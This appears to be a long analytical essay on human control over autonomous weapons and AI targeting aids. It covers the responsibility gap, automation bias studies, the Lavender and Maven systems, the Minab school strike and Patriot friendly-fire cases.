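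The next premise is that the programmers are not to blame unless they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices will increasingly reflect what it has learned rather than what the programmers wrote. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The comparison works only for a weapon that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because the makers of a weapon with fixed software can at least test what they are selling.

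Most of the dispute is about the third premise, that the commander is not responsible either. Sparrow agrees that officers are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, and extends this to the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. Sparrow argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control.

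Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This removes some of the unfairness, since that person has volunteered. But it may not supply what Sparrow wanted, because someone can agree to take the blame without deserving it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks to the chain of command, through which militaries already share out responsibility. That better describes how armies work, but it can fail, as it did in the ambulance case, where the programmers and the commander each held some responsibility but neither had both the knowledge and the duty to act on it.

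The last premise is that the machine cannot be responsible. Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would make us feel remorse if the machine turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in this way. If one did, sending it to war would no longer spare anyone, because we would have to mourn it as we would a soldier.

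Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, contends that this argument presupposes something incoherent. There is a tension in it, since the weapon has to make enough of its own decisions to excuse its commander but not enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers are in this position, because they make real choices that their commanders do not control, yet are too young to be fully responsible for them. I think the comparison shows that such a middle state exists, but it also suggests a reply to Sparrow. People blame the adults who send children to fight, and a commander might likewise be guilty of deploying a weapon that nobody could control, even if not of the particular killing.

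Sparrow's argument does not apply to the lorry-hunting munition, which matches targets to a profile and does not choose anything in Sparrow's sense. Its commander is in much the same position as an artillery officer. The more ordinary risk with weapons of this kind is that programmers know the software while commanders answer for it. Better training could close that gap, but a legal one may remain. As Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, the commander, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each plead a limited role or an unforeseeable failure, and a court might have to acquit them all.

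### Control or judgement?

The United States prefers the term "appropriate" human judgement because, in its view, someone who presses a button by reflex has control without judgement. Advocates of meaningful human control added the word "meaningful" to exclude that same person, so the two sides agree on this case. They differ over timing, since an officer can finish judging before launch, but control over each attack, as Roff and Moyes understand it, requires a new decision every time. A munition that searches for targets for six hours without a radio link might reflect careful judgement by everyone who built and launched it. The American wording could permit such a weapon, but a rule that requires a decision for each attack may not.

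Another objection is that the law does not require control at all. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that the law of armed conflict requires people to use weapons lawfully but never explicitly mentions human control. She sees little to suggest that control is a further obligation once a weapon passes its legal review. She also responds to the three elements of meaningful human control that the group Article 36 proposed in 2013. In her view, commanders already have a legal duty to gather information about an attack, and requiring a person to initiate each attack sacrifices the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. She accepts that accountability matters, but argues that it comes after the attack and does not change how the weapon behaves.

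Trabucco is right that meaningful control is not a separate rule of existing law, but lawful use depends on more than the results. A commander who launches a munition without checking the area may breach the duty to take precautions even if it hits only soldiers. People also need some information and some power over a weapon to verify targets and cancel attacks, so the existing rules require some control, though they don't use the word. The two sides disagree about how much control the rules require.

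Wood (2026), in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, accepts that people must have meaningful control over their weapons but calls some versions of the requirement "bans in disguise". Requiring a person to take part in every individual attack rules out any weapon that works without supervision, whatever its users do. It would also rule out anti-missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Wood concludes that this version of the requirement cannot serve as a general condition for using autonomous weapons.

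Wood also rejects the tracking condition, using the example of an office thermostat. The thermostat keeps the room at the temperature its owner has set, but it cannot detect that a visiting colleague has an illness that makes the cold dangerous. It therefore cannot respond to the owner's moral reason for turning up the heat, yet the owner plainly controls it. For Wood, a weapon is under meaningful control if it extends the will of a competent user, who understands it and can reasonably foresee what it will do. The user still has meaningful control if they take precautions and the weapon nevertheless misidentifies a bulldozer as a tank and hits it.

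The thermostat is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count its owner as part of the system. They also agree with Wood that control does not have to be close to the attack in time or space. On both accounts, control is lacking when the commander wrongly believes that the software recognises red crosses. The accounts differ mainly over what people are supposed to control. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. That may be a fair description of the gun, but people worry about autonomous weapons because of what they might hit. Wood's standard therefore needs a separate rule about which risks a user may take, which Wood leaves to the existing law and ethics of war.

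Wood is more worried about software that only recommends targets, because users may defer to it while formally making every decision. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) raises a similar concern. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which seemed to imply that a person's authorisation is the main safeguard. The article cites the decision-support software that armed forces have used in Gaza and Ukraine as a reason to doubt that such authorisation is enough.

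Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, criticises the word "meaningful" as vague and passive. An armed force can have a responsible chain of command and a kill switch without obliging anyone to pay attention or touch the switch. Holland Michel proposes "mindful" human control, under which the user is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases, tiredness and stress. A weapon's interface could encourage this by making the user check other sources for civilians near a target before approving an attack. After a strike, investigators could also ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the software uncritically.

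This fits the American concern with judgement, and it gives investigators something more specific to look for than "meaningful". It would be harder to write into a treaty, because weapons inspectors can examine a switch but can't observe an operator's state of mind. Holland Michel also says that nobody can rush a mindful act, which is a reason to doubt whether attention alone can provide control when an operator has five seconds to stop a diving munition.

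## Human in the loop: approving each attack

With a human in the loop, a weapon that has found a target must wait for a person to approve the attack. If the radio fails, or the operator is unsure or has fallen asleep, the weapon does not attack. A design in which the person can only veto an attack lacks this protection. But approval protects civilians only if that person can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one and has a real chance to refuse. Armed forces also have people at headquarters approve targets proposed by software before anyone launches a weapon. Most of the evidence on how well people judge targets before approving them concerns this kind of software.

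### What the operator sees, decides and sends

Suppose a loitering munition with a camera is circling above a road. Its software compares each video frame with the target profile and finds a match. It sends the operator a picture with a box around a vehicle, the label "tank", a confidence score and a position on a map. The munition keeps circling while the operator decides.

The operator has to decide whether the vehicle is a tank, whether its crew has surrendered, how many civilians are close enough to be hurt, and whether the commander's orders cover the attack. The picture may show whether it is a tank, but the other decisions depend on intelligence, the orders and whatever is just outside the frame. The label arrives with the picture, so the operator never sees the vehicle without knowing how the software classified it. The operator also doesn't see anything the software failed to flag,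 such as an ambulance parked behind a wall.

If the operator approves, the ground station sends a short coded message that identifies the target and permits the attack. The munition checks that the message is genuine, then dives, and may need nothing more from the operator. According to Just Security, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, although operators mostly piloted them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could still correct their course, rank targets and detonate after losing radio contact.

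The operator approves each attack once, before the munition dives at its target. If a bus pulls up beside the target tank during the dive, the operator needs a way to recall the munition, but a design can require approval without allowing recall. The approval requirement may also be only a software setting, which an update could remove.

### Deliberating and confirming

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) sets out the five levels of control that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, software provides a list of targets and a person chooses from it. At the third, software selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, no person is involved.

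Weapons at the first three levels all have a human in the loop, but Sharkey fully endorses only the first level. The second, choosing from a list, could be acceptable if the person has enough time and few distractions, though a ranked list is risky because people tend to choose the top option. Sharkey rejects the third level, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a human approves every attack.

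Deliberate reasoning is slow and needs attention, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and it settles on one interpretation without considering missing evidence. In Sharkey's example, an observer could mistake people loading muckrakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. If a computer has already marked the man as a target, an operator reasoning automatically will tend to agree.

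Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) slightly modified these levels. Their first level requires a person to engage with and select the target but drops the word "deliberates", so an officer who picks a target on impulse would satisfy their wording but not Sharkey's.

Sharkey's levels describe how people and software divide the work, which only roughly indicates how hard anyone thinks. An operator with an hour and a second source of information may deliberate more about a computer's suggestion than a frightened soldier does about a target found alone. Sharkey's ideal also includes full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre thought no army since the invention of the catapult had met that standard.

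### A tank formation that has scattered

An operator may approve more than one target at a time, because the Pentagon's directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group". The directive repeats the word "particular" in its examples of such groups, which include a formation of tanks and a flotilla of ships. Just Security suggests that this wording rules out categories as broad as "any armored vehicle", but the directive does not specify how narrowly an operator must define the group.

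In Just Security's example of the drone swarm, the tanks have had 20 minutes to scatter since the brigade's scouts saw them. Suppose there are ten tanks that can drive across country at 30 kilometres an hour. Each could now be anywhere within ten kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones find six tanks of the right model, several kilometres apart. Some may be among the original ten, but others may belong to a unit that surrendered that morning or, if both armies use the same model, to the brigade's own side.

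If the operator approved only those ten tanks, the drones need a way to recognise them individually, which a profile of a tank model does not provide. If the operator approved any tank of that model in the area, the drones are choosing the targets, as an autonomous weapon does. Confining the swarm to the area it was sent to search would reduce the number of unrelated tanks it might meet, but would not help it tell them from the approved ten. According to Just Security, the search arguably breaks the chain of human judgement, and if the drones then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

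With a working radio link, the drones could send the operator a picture of each tank, and the operator could approve each attack. Without a link, the brigade could program the drones to abort the attack unless they find several tanks close together. Under either solution, approval is valid only while the facts it was based on remain true. The Pentagon's definition has no such limit, so a weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if the situation has changed since the decision to attack.

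### Experiments on automation bias

Even when the facts have not changed, the person may approve an attack too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Sharkey cites a 2006 study in which the engineer Mary Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

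In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each picture. In these rounds they gave an answer, then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

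People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an AI. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and that more knowledge corrects this.

But the experiment is better evidence of who listens to software than of who is misled by it, because the advice was often right and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Taking advice may also have been sensible because the average participant could barely tell the two kinds of aircraft apart. In five practice rounds with no time limit, the average score was 2.65, when guessing would have scored 2.5.

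Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes more directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer.

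In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, and the civilians 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

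That is a large difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, more of them had studied science or engineering, and they had scored 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The adjustments may not account for every such difference. The measure also leaves out anyone whose first answer matched the AI's mistake and who kept that answer, although in a war that strike would go ahead too. Participants gave their first answer before they saw the advice, whereas the munition's operator sees the label and the picture together, which may make it harder to disagree with the label.

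The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. Refusing correct advice can also kill. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Teaching operators to distrust software in general would therefore not be enough.

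### What a reviewer changes

Suppose software flags 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct targets.

| | Correct targets | Wrong targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by the reviewer | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Approved for attack | 882 | 70 | 952 |

Suppose a weapon system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a human reviewer approves 952, including 70 of the wrong ones. The review reduces the share of wrong targets from 10% to 7.4%. To reduce it to about 1%, the reviewer would have to catch 91 of the 100 errors instead of 30. An inspector would learn little from the approval rate of about 95%, since a perfect reviewer would have approved 90%.

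More accurate software may make the reviewer less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an improved program makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000, and the reviewer, who has come to rely on it, catches two of them. The reviewer then approves 18 wrong targets instead of 70. That is a much better result, but almost all of the improvement comes from the software, and the person who formally decides every attack now has hardly any effect on which mistakes occur.

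The example also assumes the reviewer has an independent way to spot mistakes. If the reviewer and the software rely on the same faulty record, the reviewer may catch none of the errors that record causes.

### Lavender

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used software to help choose targets that people then approved. These programs are decision aids, not autonomous weapons, but the person who approves the targets does much the same job as the operator of a munition that needs permission to attack.

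According to Kahn and colleagues, the Israeli military has used two such systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed intelligence officers as saying that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They said they did this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied the account and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

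Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, automation bias may not have been the main problem. Commanders who accept a 10% error rate have accepted most of the mistakes before any officer reviews a name. An officer who quickly approves a target because it meets the required level of confidence is following a rule, and training that officer to be more sceptical would achieve little unless the commanders also changed the rule.

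### Maven and the school in Minab

The American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including which munitions to use. Staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

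Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are for an older version, so they are weak evidence of how the system performed in 2026.

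On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajara Tayyiba primary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. According to Just Security, video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base beside the school, experts judged photographs of missile fragments consistent with Tomahawk parts, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The school had once been part of the base, but satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that it was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

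By July, the American government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of its investigation, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). *Newsweek* reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. The public therefore knows about the cause mostly from leaks. Several news organisations have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to an outdated entry from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

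The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays what three sources told CNN. They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own targeting software. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note that identified one target as a school.

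AI's role is disputed. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed excessive reliance on Maven, wrong intelligence and outdated images among the causes, according to the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Semafor's sources, however, blame people and outdated data. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to tell reporters whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision, but this is not a finding of the inquiry.

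These accounts are compatible if Maven recommended the site because of an old database entry that people had failed to correct, and an officer then approved it. Nobody outside the inquiry can yet say whether a slower process without Maven would have found the mistake. But if a person did approve the strike, as American doctrine requires, that approval did not save the school. According to Semafor, the outdated information would have given reviewers little reason to question the target, although comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the added walls and separate entrance. Like the soldier in Devitt's tank watching a false feed, the reviewers would have believed the same thing whether or not it was true.

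### Training, interfaces and time

Supporters of human approval can reply that these are failures of practice, which better training, better interfaces and more time could correct. The West Point results are encouraging about training, though they do not prove cause and effect. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, while comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two. An operator ought to pay attention to how well a system has been tested. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people with little confidence in their own ability, those with more background in AI made more accurate use of its corrections. Their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

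Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective interface designs encourage people to think critically and check for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, so adding a confidence score or a paragraph of reasons may not help. A designer could instead hide the software's label until the operator has recorded an opinion, as in the experiments, or require a recent image from another source.

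After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged the school, because it uses data from outside the military's list. But if CNN's sources are right, the software was already showing warnings, and officials chose to ignore them. A program that blocks approval until someone has looked at a recent image would be harder to ignore than a warning, though it would slow the attack.

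It is also unclear how much better the results have been when people approved targets with AI's help. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI-assisted targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, since armed forces may change their tactics and rules at the same time as their software.

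Time is the hardest of the three to provide. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, points out that operators of air defences often have only a couple of seconds to authorise an attack, and must use systems too complex for them to understand fully. Training cannot give them more time. A headquarters planning strikes on buildings can choose to spend longer on checks. Checking each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of twenty doing nothing else. The buildings will still be there afterwards, but the scattered tanks could drive another five kilometres in ten minutes, so an operator who takes longer to check them may approve an attack on a place they have already left.

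## Human on the loop: supervising a weapon and stopping it

With a human on the loop, an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, even if the supervisor has fallen asleep.

Armed forces accept this risk where people would be too slow to approve each shot. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system and the US Navy's Aegis system for warships have been in service since the 1980s. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) explains that such systems have automatic modes to cope with air or missile raids that would overwhelm their operators. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

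The argument that a veto gives people control assumes that the operator will notice when the weapon is about to attack the wrong target, that there will be time to act, and that the weapon will stop when ordered to. The veto fails if any of these assumptions is false. If each held in nine out of ten dangerous situations, independently of the others, the veto would work in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of them, or about 73%.

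### Noticing a mistake

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question went to Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, and he recounts it in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He answered that people cannot watch closely for long periods in which nothing unusual happens, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to.

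An operator can be wide awake and still lack situational awareness, which means perceiving what is there, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that operators lose it when they have too much to do, and also when they have too little and become bored. A supervisor may switch between boredom and overload in a few seconds.

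Operators who identify aircraft by hand all day build up a picture of who is flying where. When software does the identifying, they have less reason to maintain that picture and must rebuild it before judging whether the software has made a mistake. According to Hawley, operators who supervise software detect problems later, take longer to respond, and over the years lose skills they no longer practise. They may also need more training than before, because they have to know how the software reaches its conclusions to spot a wrong one. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which intervention matters most are hard to rehearse.

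Automation bias makes this worse, because a supervisor who trusts the software too much can let a mistaken attack go ahead by doing nothing.

The mistakes may also be extremely rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units had observed every flight once, they would have had about 2.5 million opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. An error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. No unit saw every flight, so this overstates the opportunities, but it shows why a crew might never have seen the software make such a mistake before having to catch one.

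### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into the first. Early on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, appear on their display. It seemed to be coming straight at them, so they fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

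Several safeguards had failed by then. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, so a descending Tornado matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Patriot also sent the aircraft a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit instruments may not have shown it. A second, unencrypted set of codes might have identified the aircraft, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

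The crew also had few other ways to find out what the symbol represented. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

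US Central Command reached a milder conclusion, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. This is compatible with the British inquiry's findings, which counted the rules themselves among the causes. By the British account the crew launched the missile, so they may have approved a launch too hastily rather than failed to veto one. The case is still evidence about whether a crew would notice a mistake, because they had the same display and gaps in their knowledge as they would have had in automatic mode.

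After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports reinforced each other, and the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the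 launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Hawley's account differs on two points. He attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference rather than a real missile. He also says that the officer in charge at the command centre meant only to prepare for a launch when he or she said "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

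Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators were fooled. It mentions an order to launch, which may be the one Hawley describes. If Hawley is right, the officer removed the safeguard while believing it was still in place. The standby setting worked as a veto only if the person using it remembered what another setting would do once standby was lifted.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crew had no reason to think they had fired at an aircraft. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

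Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces both shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not include this information. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a similar explanation from an Army briefing, that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

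Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units in the war (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so this was about one such engagement per 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths. It still called for operators to have more control, because largely automatic operation, though suited to heavy missile attacks, did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft.

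The Army added incidents like these to its training and taught crews to question the system's output. But Hawley observed similar errors in a 2006 test of new software, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported in 2015 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. These findings suggest that the warning from two fatal accidents was not enough to make supervisors reliable. Longer training might still work, since by Hawley's account the Army never lengthened it substantially.

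### Twenty seconds

An operator who does notice a mistake needs time to stop it. Suppose a battery in automatic mode launches a missile that will reach an aircraft in 20 seconds. The table shows how long each step needed to stop the missile takes. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| An alert gets the operator's attention | 3 | 3 |
| The operator understands the situation | 8 | 11 |
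| The operator decides to abort | 4 | 15 |
| The order reaches the missile | 1 | 16 |
| The missile aborts | 2 | 18 |

The operator saves the aircraft with two seconds to spare. Suppose the battery launches a second missile at the same moment, at a different aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so the second missile has to wait. The operator turns to it after 15 seconds, understands the problem after 23 and decides after 27. The missile would abort after 30 seconds, but it hits the aircraft after 20.

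The operator can stop both missiles only if the second launch comes at least ten seconds after the first. Better radios would hardly help, because almost all the delay comes from the operator's thinking. Even if the order arrived and took effect instantly, the operator would not finish deciding about the second missile until seven seconds after impact.

An operator who ordered everything to stop could skip the 12 seconds of understanding and deciding, and abort both missiles within six seconds of launch. But if one of the two targets was an incoming missile, that order would let it through. A "stop all" button is therefore more useful when a weapon is attacking, because the operator can usually try again later, than when it is defending a ship.

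Accounts of the Tornado case conflict on how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The British inquiry found that they had about one minute, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had a minute, a crew as quick as the imaginary operator could have thought it through with most of the time left, so the main failure was in what they knew and how they had learned to react. If they had under ten seconds, they would still have been working out what the symbol meant when time ran out. On either account, more time might have saved the Tornado, because it was about to change its path.

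A warning can also fail to reach the person who could act on it. In December 2024, after hours of defending against drones and missiles in the Red Sea, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* recounts that commanders saw the disaster coming too late to prevent it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile, and that someone soon called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." News of the mistake spread through the chain of command while there was still time to fire, but the people with the right information were not the ones who could stop the firing, whatever mode the ship was in. Both airmen ejected safely, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases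 Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a missile missed a second jet by about 100 feet.

### How many weapons can one person supervise?

Engineers who study teams of robots have a formula for the number that one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can stay active by itself and how long a person must spend on it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the form

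fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore acceptable performance. Suppose a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to 60 / 15 = 4 other drones. Including the first drone, the operator can supervise five, a number called the fan-out.

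That figure assumes an operator who never keeps a drone waiting. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time, WT, to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from five to three.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect in a simulation in which one person supervised four aircraft sent to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft followed a prepared plan, while the operator monitored them, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired their weapons. Accounting for waiting times cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, and the biggest cause was loss of situational awareness. The prediction still fell by 36% under "management by exception", an arrangement close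 to having a human on the loop, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects. Automation had shortened the queue, but operators still failed to notice when an aircraft needed them.

Even these estimates may be too high. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula only as an upper limit. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that earlier models often overestimate fan-out. It distinguishes how long a robot can actually manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who misjudges this may check some drones too often and others too late.

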